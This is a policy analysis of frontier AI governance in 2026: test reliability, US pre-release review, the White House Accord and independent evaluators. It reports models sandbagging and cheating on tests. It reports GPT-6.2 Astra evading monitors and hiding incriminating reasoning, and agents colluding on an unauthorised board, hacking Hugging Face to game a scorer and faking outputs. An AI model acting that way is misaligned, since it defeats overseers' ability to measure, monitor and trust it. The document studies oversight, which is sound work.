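OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August, when its models were approaching or reaching tiers that mostly dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company wants the new version to cover training as well as release. It has also proposed common thresholds at which every leading developer would have to show that its safeguards work before continuing, as *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports. OpenAI argues, much as Anthropic does,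 that a company that holds back alone can lose ground. The proposal doesn't yet specify where the first threshold would be or how a developer would pass it.

Google DeepMind promised less from the start. Its 2024 framework treated more precise testing and a hold on development as possible responses to a model that reached an alert level before safeguards were ready.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found conditions for halting development in 8 of 12 company policies. OpenAI's two-week pause shows that a leading developer can stop some training without outside orders, but an accident prompted the pause, and OpenAI alone decided when to end it.

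### Whether the tests can support a legal duty

A company can act on a test result it merely finds worrying, but a regulator who wants to fine a developer or block a release needs a result that will survive a challenge, ideally one that another laboratory can reproduce. Capability tests often don't produce such results.

A model's score depends heavily on how much effort testers put into elicitation and how much computation they let the model use. AISI has found that raising the limit on computation changes both the measured ability and the apparent speed of progress. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so a limit of 50 million would have turned more than half of its successes into failures. The fastest run used about 22 million, assuming the same cost per token. A tester who stopped every run at 10 million would probably have recorded no successes and might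 have reported that the network was safe. For several models on the earlier range, most of AISI's data covered runs only up to that point.

METR found commitments on elicitation in only 7 of the 12 policies. A legal duty would have to set minimums for at least the computation, the tools and the number of attempts. Otherwise a developer could stay in a lower tier by testing less thoroughly.

Tests also stop being useful once every new model scores close to 100%, as Astra did on ExploitBench, because the scores no longer distinguish a model that has just reached a tier from one far beyond it. AISI's chief executive had expected Zero Energy to last much longer, but two models solved it the first time AISI used it on them. If a law named particular tests, legislators would need to replace them faster than most legislatures act. A regulator could update them more easily, but it would need the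 staff and money to build new ones.

Models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested or deliberately perform below their ability, so a low score is weaker evidence of what they can do than a high score.

High scores can also mislead, because a model may reach the goal by exploiting a fault in the test. That shows some skill, but perhaps not the skill that the tier describes. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability tests. Testers therefore have to read the records of each run, which can be very long, before reporting what the score means.

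Chance matters most near the boundary of a tier. Claude Mythos Preview finished the earlier range in 3 of 10 attempts, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%. Those ten attempts could not show whether the model was above or below a legal threshold of 50%. Thirty successes in 100 attempts would narrow the interval to between 21% and 40%, entirely below the threshold. More attempts are often affordable. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, 100 runs of Zero Energy would cost about $17,000, a trivial amount for a frontier developer.

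Repeating a test does not reduce the larger uncertainty about what its result implies outside the test. Twelve successes in twelve runs leave little doubt that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve Zero Energy, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would perform against a bank with a security team and ten years of old software. The uncertainty is greater still in biology, because nobody can let a volunteer build a real weapon to find out whether a model helps.

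Testing can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. The agents that hacked Hugging Face were working on a cyber evaluation, and agents in a routine AISI test acted against real people and organisations. A law that required more testing would therefore also have to set security standards for the testers.

These problems make capability tests a poor basis for a rule with a single pass mark. They matter less for a rule that requires a developer to have good grounds for calling a model safe. Inconclusive tests were enough to justify ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 because Anthropic could not rule out the danger.

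### Models that stay inside the company

A company's own staff use a new model before customers do. OpenAI knew by early August that Astra might be Critical, and customers could not use it until September.

The danger from automating AI research is mostly inside the company, because a model that does the work of a research team can speed up the development of its successors without being released to customers. In 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach its AI research tiers.

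OpenAI's experience suggests that companies have been slow to protect themselves from their own models. Before the Hugging Face incident, which agents caused while running a test, OpenAI monitored its internal coding agents and its main reinforcement-learning runs, but not every test or training run in which a model could use tools. It has since extended monitoring to all tool use by Astra. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model must now also pass alignment tests, which check whether it stays within its instructions, before staff can use it, and then go through a period of restricted use before wider access.

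These safeguards depend partly on reading the model's chain of thought, which is getting harder. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down incriminating reasoning. Astra also sometimes succeeded when instructed to evade OpenAI's monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found that Astra broke security restrictions less often than its predecessor, so the model may be both better behaved and harder to supervise. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out separate protections for research, internal use and public release.

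An outside authority knows little about this period. The American state laws require a summary of internal risks every three months, but Astra went from first warning to release in less than a month. If developers had to report when a model may have reached a tier, as OpenAI did voluntarily on 7 August, an authority would have at least some time to respond.

### Proposed remedies

Developers can build in a safety margin by setting a warning threshold below the level of real danger. This works best with tests at fixed intervals of compute. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic planned to test each time effective compute grew fourfold, with a sixfold safety margin.

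Suppose a dangerous ability appears at an effective compute of D. With a sixfold margin, tests should give a warning from D/6 onward. If the developer tests after each fourfold increase in effective compute, the worst case is a test just below D/6 that finds nothing. The next test then comes just below two-thirds of D and gives the warning before the model becomes dangerous. The interval between tests has to be smaller than the margin, because if the developer tested only after each tenfold increase, the second test could come at about 1.7 times D, when the model was already dangerous.

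The calculation assumes that ability rises steadily with effective compute, which reasoning training has made doubtful. R1-Zero's large improvement in mathematics took a small fraction of the compute DeepSeek had spent on pre-training, so a fourfold interval measured in ordinary training compute would not have required any test during that training. Anthropic's first policy also required a test every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools, and the company later extended this to six months. Reinforcement learning like R1's can finish in two weeks, which is less than either interval. To catch such gains, intervals would have to count post-training compute separately or depend on the scores of intermediate versions.

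A wider margin catches more dangerous models but also puts more harmless ones under strict safeguards. For misuse, that burden is bearable when the safeguards are narrow, like the classifiers Anthropic added to Opus 4. The burden is much greater when the safeguard is to stop training.

The other main remedy is to place the burden of proof on the developer, who would have to make a safety case for each new model and apply the next tier's safeguards if the case was too weak. AISI has published a template for a safety case that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks. A regulator would examine the argument and the testing behind it, including the effort spent on elicitation, instead of checking one score against a pass mark. Weak testing would count against the developer, which removes the incentive to test badly.

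This burden of proof is manageable only if the next tier has known, achievable safeguards. Anthropic had them for Opus 4. OpenAI had to devise many of them in August 2026 while Astra was already running, and Anthropic has concluded that it may be unable to meet the highest standards alone. If no adequate safeguard exists, the burden of proof acts as a pause rule, because a developer who cannot prove that a model is safe has to stop.

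## US government review before release in 2026

In the spring of 2026, no federal statute required a developer to get permission before releasing an AI model, but by July the US government had forced two models off the market and delayed the general release of a third. It used an executive order that describes review as voluntary, export rules never before applied to a chatbot in this way, and a request to OpenAI.

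### The order of 2 June

In April Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had unusually strong hacking abilities. President Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave federal agencies 60 days to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities and to design a voluntary framework for reviewing the models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US signals intelligence, designates a model a "covered frontier model" if it passes a certain threshold on the test.

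Measured capability therefore triggers the review, and the cutoff is secret. A company can calculate before a training run whether it will exceed 10^26 operations, but it has to ask whether the NSA considers the finished model covered. The test measures only cyber abilities, so it would miss a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon.

Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it goes to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these organisations together, and give them early access partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences. The public gets access only after the partners, so it may wait much longer than 30 days, although press reports usually describe the period as 30 days before release.

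Under section 3(c), the review provisions do not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The section doesn't stop agencies from using their existing powers, which another clause preserves, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, the department ordered Anthropic by letter to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Bloomberg called the order unprecedented in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

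The department relied on export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export. According to a Harvard Law Review blog essay, the letter imposed a licence requirement on the two models by name.

Lawyers disagree about whether the rules reach that far. The rules control the "release" of technology, and a customer who uses Fable receives its answers, not its parameters. One possible argument is that a foreign company could use those answers to distil the model. The essay rejects this by analogy with ordinary software, where sharing a program in machine-readable form doesn't count as releasing its source code just because someone might laboriously extract it. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested that individual answers could be controlled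 technology if they contain information needed to develop controlled items. The essay objects that the letter named the models, not particular answers. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

The government did not publish its evidence. Anthropic received only a verbal account of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. As the company understood it, the method was to ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration that turned up a few minor, previously known flaws, and found that other public models could identify them too. It argued that applying this standard to everyone would halt nearly all new frontier releases.

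Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, and officials may have had evidence they could not share. But some outsiders also doubted the government's case. Alex Stamos, a security expert, told Tech Policy Press that many public models could do what the jailbreak had made Fable do.

Even if the danger was real, export control was poorly suited to it. The order applied to Anthropic's foreign engineers but not to an American criminal using the same jailbreak. Such a criminal lost access only because the company decided to switch the models off for everyone.

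Anthropic had few grounds for contesting the order. There was no published standard to compare Fable with and there were no written findings to rebut. The June executive order creates no rights that companies can enforce in court. The statute behind the export rules also exempts most of the department's decisions from ordinary judicial review, which leaves mainly constitutional claims and claims that officials exceeded their powers.

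Anthropic complied with the letter and negotiated with the government, which on 26 June let it restore access to Mythos 5 for selected organisations. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the controls (post reproduced in Willison, 2026). Access began to return on 1 July, nineteen days after the letter.

A court challenge might have taken about six months, judging by a separate dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. In a conflict that began in February, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) reported that a federal judge found the government's actions "illegal and baseless" on 28 August. A company can ask for an emergency ruling, but a final judgment after six months is of little use because the model may have a successor by then.

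### The staged release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

OpenAI had been previewing the model to officials for about a month. It had thought it might have to stagger the release, but Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company did not expect the government to approve each customer. The limited preview opened on 26 June to about 20 partners. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that officials were approving access "customer by customer" (Quartz, 2026). Tech Policy Press notes that the criteria for choosing the partners remain unpublished.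 OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary but told customers it did not want such a process to become the "long-term default", according to Fortune (2026).

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation then ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July, thirteen days after the preview opened and about six weeks after officials first saw the model.

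Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) described the government's decision as a green light. A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

### The unpublished framework

The government made both interventions before it had finished the framework meant to govern them. The final seven-page version is dated 31 July. Officials went through it with invited companies on 4 August and planned to show it only to participants, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The June order made the test and its threshold secret but did not classify the framework, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported.

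Some of the framework's contents leaked. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that a covered model must be closed (its developer does not release the parameters), have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the review, the model must stay in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration take part, and no single office is in charge.

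At the August meeting, officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. This means the government tests something close to what customers will get, but the developer may already have used the model internally for months.

Leaving open models out of the review is harder to justify on security grounds. Anthropic could withdraw Fable within hours, but nobody can recall parameters that thousands of people have downloaded, so a check before release matters more for an open model. If open models keep following closed ones as closely as DeepSeek's R1 followed o1, reviewing only the closed ones may give defenders a few months at most.

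Companies that were not at the August meeting could not tell whether the rules applied to them, and Fortune (2026) found that smaller developers were unhappy about this. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework, the list of trusted partners and the legal basis for the system. It sued on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

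On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, citing national security, confidential business information and the privacy of presidential and legal advice. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government had reached an agreement with the nonprofit in September but refused anyway. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) found no court ruling on the refusal by 6 November.

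The government had to provide an index of what it was withholding. The index lists 28 messages, dated 25 June to 17 September, in which officials told developers which partners could have early access to a covered model. Officials were therefore clearing partners five weeks before they finished the framework, and they continued afterwards.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because developers could train their models to do well or badly on a published hacking test, and detailed results could help attackers. But neither concern justifies keeping companies from knowing who makes the decision, how long it can take or how to challenge it. A columnist at Semafor offered a more innocent explanation, that the government has not yet developed much of a review method. If so, publishing the framework would do little harm.

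### The White House Accord

The summer's hacking incidents raised a different problem, because some of the models involved had escaped during tests, before any customer used them. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia.

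Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should set up:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking outside systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
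4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company acts on them.

The accord covers both training and release, while the June framework largely leaves out training. But the accord sets no deadline for establishing the four layers and no penalty for failing to do so. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and they acknowledged in the text that Congress or regulators might one day turn the measures into law.

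Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei described it as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility".

A company that signed the accord but never hired an auditor would not be breaking any law. State law could make parts of the promise enforceable. California, for instance, could fine a large developer that wrote the four layers into its published safety framework and then didn't follow them. Illinois will require outside audits regardless of the accord. Anthropic and OpenAI have since brought outside evaluators into their companies, but the accord could not have forced them to.

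A moral obligation can still influence a company if outsiders can see when the company breaks it, but here the findings go to a committee of the company's own board. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Another internal team would not have solved that problem, but an independent board committee might have if the warnings had reached it and it had been willing to overrule the executives.

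### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government now licenses frontier models in practice. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for Lawfare, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who may read it and whether developers can still share models with foreign governments. Britain's AISI has since published its tests of GPT-6 Astra, so some sharing continues, but the framework could still restrict access before release.

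Conner had set out the full argument in August, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Together, the administration's steps let the White House decide what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can use it, though no single step created a licence. The export order showed what could happen to a company that did not cooperate. OpenAI accepted a limited launch two weeks after the government had shut down its rival's best models, so its consent is weak evidence that it felt free to refuse.

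Conner also worries about favouritism. A president could give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other, or delay one company's model while letting a competitor his family had invested in go ahead. These cases are hypothetical, but outsiders would struggle to detect a real one without published criteria or reasons. The concern extends beyond the left. In June, a post from the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already called the system a de facto involuntary licensing regime.

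In its reply, the administration cites the text of the June order and says that companies decide for themselves. This is legally correct for GPT-5.6, since no known rule obliged OpenAI to wait. Just Security argues that the president could not have imposed such a rule without a statute, and the order does not invoke one. The reply is incorrect for Fable and Mythos, because the Commerce Department's order was compulsory and explicitly required a licence.

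Conner's description therefore fits June and early July well. Whether it fits later releases is uncertain, because the government is withholding the records that might show this.

The arrangement's one real advantage is speed. Commerce got two models off the market in hours, while the EU's AI Office was still assessing replies about the summer's incidents in December. A government that discovered a truly dangerous model would need to act as fast as Commerce did, but it would also need a limit on how long an emergency restriction could last without a fuller justification. The 30-day limit in the June order applies to the government's early access, and no public rule covers what happens if officials still have concerns when the 30 days end.

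Under an ordinary licensing law, a developer would know what it had to prove, and if it failed, it would get written reasons and could appeal. Under the 2026 arrangement, a company's safest course is to consult officials early and do what they ask, even when it thinks they are wrong. This favours companies with good access to the White House, and the public has no way to tell whether a review was careful or political.

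Neither Conner nor Anthropic objects to the government having the power to block a release. In its June statement, Anthropic supported such a power within a "transparent, fair, clear" statutory process, and Conner would add mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Several bills before Congress would create such a power.

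## Independent evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

A government that wants to block a dangerous model has to know what the model can do, and the company that built it has most of that knowledge. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting evaluators employed by other organisations work inside the companies, using internal records and unreleased models.

Earlier evaluators usually tested a nearly finished model remotely, shortly before its release. In June, METR (2026) remotely tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 difficult software tasks. The tasks could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, and METR relied partly on additional evidence from Anthropic to judge that progress was roughly on trend. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a final model could not have caught the Hugging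 Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also can't show whether a company monitors all its agents or how its staff respond to an alarm.

### What the evaluators can see and publish

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to give outside evaluators "employee-like access", and Sam Altman soon made the same pledge for OpenAI. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work with roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors. The team has six people, and Anthropic supplies their computers and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report.

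The loss of the veto is a real change. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under older terms. They saw only the company's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have suppressed their review or cut any part of it. Anthropic did neither, but under terms like those, the public might never learn that a company had suppressed a review.

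OpenAI announced its arrangements on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, each covering a limited subject. Apollo Research studies whether models covertly work against their developers. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire is a company that analyses the computations inside models.

| Evaluator | Work | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with continuing access assess risks from the company's models and practices | METR publishes its results; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
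| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people spend four months checking whether models subvert their developers and whether safeguards would detect it | Two reports, subject to redaction of confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | One assessment of misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement-learning run so far, and a planned one of the monitoring system | Independent publication, subject to redaction and delay |
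| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff spend six weeks, starting in early December, reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests | One report, subject to redaction, with no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Researchers analyse models' internal workings to monitor and debug training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

OpenAI's assessors can get model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring records and conversations with researchers, but only as far as each assessment requires. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce more access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but finds that the deal falls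 short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presents the deal as fulfilling the White House Accord.

Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI can ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as an essential part of the agreement.

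Transluce's restriction on internal-only models is harder to defend. It will have access to at least one such model, and in the months before release an embedded evaluator can see things that nobody else outside the company can. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the directors would learn about a problem that the public would not.

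Neither company has announced that an evaluator can stop a training run or a release. An evaluator who finds something alarming can tell staff, publish within the agreed limits and, at OpenAI, appeal to executives and the board committee, but the company decides what to do.

### What METR learned at Anthropic

Two reviews of the risk from AI that automates research show how much access matters. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, using some non-public material. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the report's conclusion that the risk was very low because of other evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have rejected that conclusion based on the report's evidence alone.

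METR could read the private version of the August report and a large amount of other internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Reviewers also needed the private version to compare Anthropic's public claim with its own estimate. The company told the public that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that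 "roughly two" would have told readers more.

The public still has to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR could state its main conclusions freely and describe the kinds of evidence removed. But much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways, so another expert who saw it might reach a different conclusion.

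Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is scientifically premature. She explains that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims that someone could check. The field is young, and experts will find it hard to agree on better methods if they can't examine one another's evidence.

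### The Hugging Face investigation

METR had already tried a shorter investigation at OpenAI. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They had planned to stay for two, but OpenAI invited them back twice because the first data sets had gaps. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports the results, which Greenblatt (2026) summarised in a post with the same title.

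The investigators received about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the agents' raw chains of thought, and spoke to OpenAI staff. They took no payment. Apart from cuts noted in the report, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the investigators' conclusions.

Those records were enough to reconstruct much of what happened. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents meant to work separately used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on a cyber test. This led to the attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 agents joined, most often to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. An internal OpenAI model did most of the work, and GPT-5.6 Sol did roughly 5%. More than 7% of the transcripts contained outputs that agents had deliberately faked, mostly in easily spotted trials, but the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

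Motive is hard to establish from outside, and the chains of thought were essential for establishing it here. From Hugging Face's server records alone, an investigator could have seen the intrusion but not that most agents were trying to score well on a test.

The investigation's limits were just as important. OpenAI reported that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and that their compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July, but the investigation covered neither. It also didn't cover the full extent of the security breach, the effectiveness of the safeguards or the quality of OpenAI's repairs. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model, so the investigators couldn't question it or test what it would have done in slightly different circumstances.

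They also depended on AI to read the transcripts, using about $400,000 worth of computation at OpenAI's public prices. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, did most of the reading. One AI-written account did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously, and METR judged it substantially misleading. METR had no specific evidence that this was intentional, but an investigator should be able to check the work with another developer's model, at least on a sample.

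The investigation therefore gives a fairly reliable account of one week but provides little evidence about why OpenAI's training produced such agents or whether the company has fixed the problem. In late July, about a month before publishing these results, METR called for companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's work, as The Decoder reported. This would help only if the investigators could choose the period they examine and the questions they ask.

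### Four levels of assurance

The term "independent review" can describe a week spent reading a company's slides or a year with access to its servers. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish such reviews.

| Level | Evidence | What the reviewer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tests of a particular system, and information that the company mostly supplies | The system has certain properties, provided the company's information is correct |
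| 2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a wider look at the company | Company-wide risks are under control, with some remaining trust in the company |
| 3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, with few untested assumptions | The same, with much less dependence on the company's word |
| 4 | Enough independent evidence to expose a serious deception | The company has not misled the reviewer about anything material |

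Suppose a company claims it monitors every AI agent its staff use. At the first level, a reviewer might read a description of the monitor and test it on examples. At the second, the reviewer might interview engineers and examine internal logs. At the third, the reviewer would take logs directly from the systems that produce them and look for gaps. At the fourth, the reviewer would have to rule out agents running on chips the company never mentioned, which requires an independent account of all the company's computation.

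The paper describes the first level as the best existing practice as of January and recommends it for frontier AI in general. It recommends the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Nobody can yet carry out audits at the third or fourth level, for technical and organisational reasons.

METR's work at Anthropic has several features of the second level, since METR could compare the company's private and public claims. Transluce's pilot looks closer to the first level, because it covers selected tests for six weeks. Neither evaluation could rule out a determined deception.

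The paper also recommends that findings expire when the facts behind them change, because new models and software can make an accurate conclusion misleading within weeks. Staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, who have an interest in more auditing, helped write it. The levels are still useful, partly because they show how weak current reviews are.

### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own evaluators. The people Transluce sends also need OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company has good reason to screen anyone who will handle its secrets, but it could also use that power to keep out a demanding critic.

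Not all evaluators take payment from the companies they evaluate. Transluce takes none from OpenAI, which covers only computation, equipment and workspace. METR's standard policy is to refuse payment for its independent assessments, and by August it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, according to its list of updates. Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm, to evaluate it, though Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also helps businesses adopt Anthropic's models under a partnership announced in December 2025, so an unwelcome finding could put that partnership at risk as well as the evaluation fee.

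OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the offer down. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work more than independent assessment. The work may well make OpenAI's training safer, but it shouldn't count as outside review unless Goodfire publishes findings that OpenAI might dislike.

An evaluator that refuses payment still depends on companies for access. METR's reports are valuable because companies show it things that others can't see, and a company can stop doing so. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has and METR has too few people for the job. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks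 METR would probably have to withdraw if it were subject to the independence rules for accountants.

Gyges is right about authority but goes too far in dismissing the whole arrangement. METR criticised Anthropic's evidence in May. Anthropic later gave METR more access, and in November METR questioned Anthropic's reading of a threshold. Both cases were fairly easy, though, because METR agreed each time that the risk was low. A finding that threatened an imminent release would be a harder test.

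The shortage of qualified people makes these problems worse. Many of those who understand how companies train frontier models learned it by working at one, including METR's founder, Beth Barnes, who came from OpenAI. OpenAI's protocols provide for disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, and *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends such periods for moves in both directions. A long cooling-off period would reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but would also exclude some of the best candidates. Because few evaluation groups exist, companies also share them. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Google and Meta as well. A blind spot in METR's methods could therefore affect all four companies at once.

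The law encourages evaluators to be cautious about what they disclose. An evaluator who reveals too much may be sued for breach of confidentiality, while one who wrongly reassures the public risks mainly embarrassment. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends legal protection for auditors who work in good faith and follow accepted practice. These conditions are sensible because complete immunity would leave careless auditors with little to fear.

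Giving evaluators more access also gives thieves another target. METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on its systems. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in May, attackers tried to reach internal data through a part of METR's network that it had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

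### Bank examiners and financial auditors

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, some of whom work alongside a bank's employees. Both are continuously present, so they can learn how a company works before something goes wrong. But a bank can't choose its examiners or send them away, and the agency that employs them can order changes, impose fines and restrict the bank's business. American law also bars senior examiners, for a year after they leave the agency, from working for a bank they supervised. METR has none of these powers or restrictions, though the public can learn more from its work, because bank examiners' reports are normally secret.

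Bank examiners still miss problems, or find them and don't push hard enough to get them fixed. When a JPMorgan Chase trading office lost over $6 billion in 2012, one US regulator alone had about 65 examiners on site at the bank, more than ten times the size of METR's team at Anthropic. A Senate inquiry found that the bank had left the office's results out of some of its reports, and that the examiners had been slow to notice. At Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023, supervisors had found many of the problems, but the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that they had not pressed hard enough for repairs. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The JPMorgan case is an argument for letting evaluators search a company's records themselves, and the Silicon Valley Bank case is an argument for attaching a consequence to what they find.

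Financial auditors are more like Accenture, because the company they examine hires and pays them. But auditors can check a company's claims against accounting standards, which define terms such as profit and debt. AI evaluators have no comparable standards for claims such as "the risk is low". Investors can also sue an auditor over a careless opinion, which gives the auditor a reason to resist a client.

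Enron showed that payment can distort an audit. In 2000 the energy company paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Congress responded in 2002 by limiting the non-audit services auditors can sell to a client, making lead partners rotate off an account after five years, and creating a public board to inspect audit firms. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a similar "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw a firm's accreditation. Such a body would need agreed methods to enforce, and AI evaluation has few yet.

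### A review before the next capability tier

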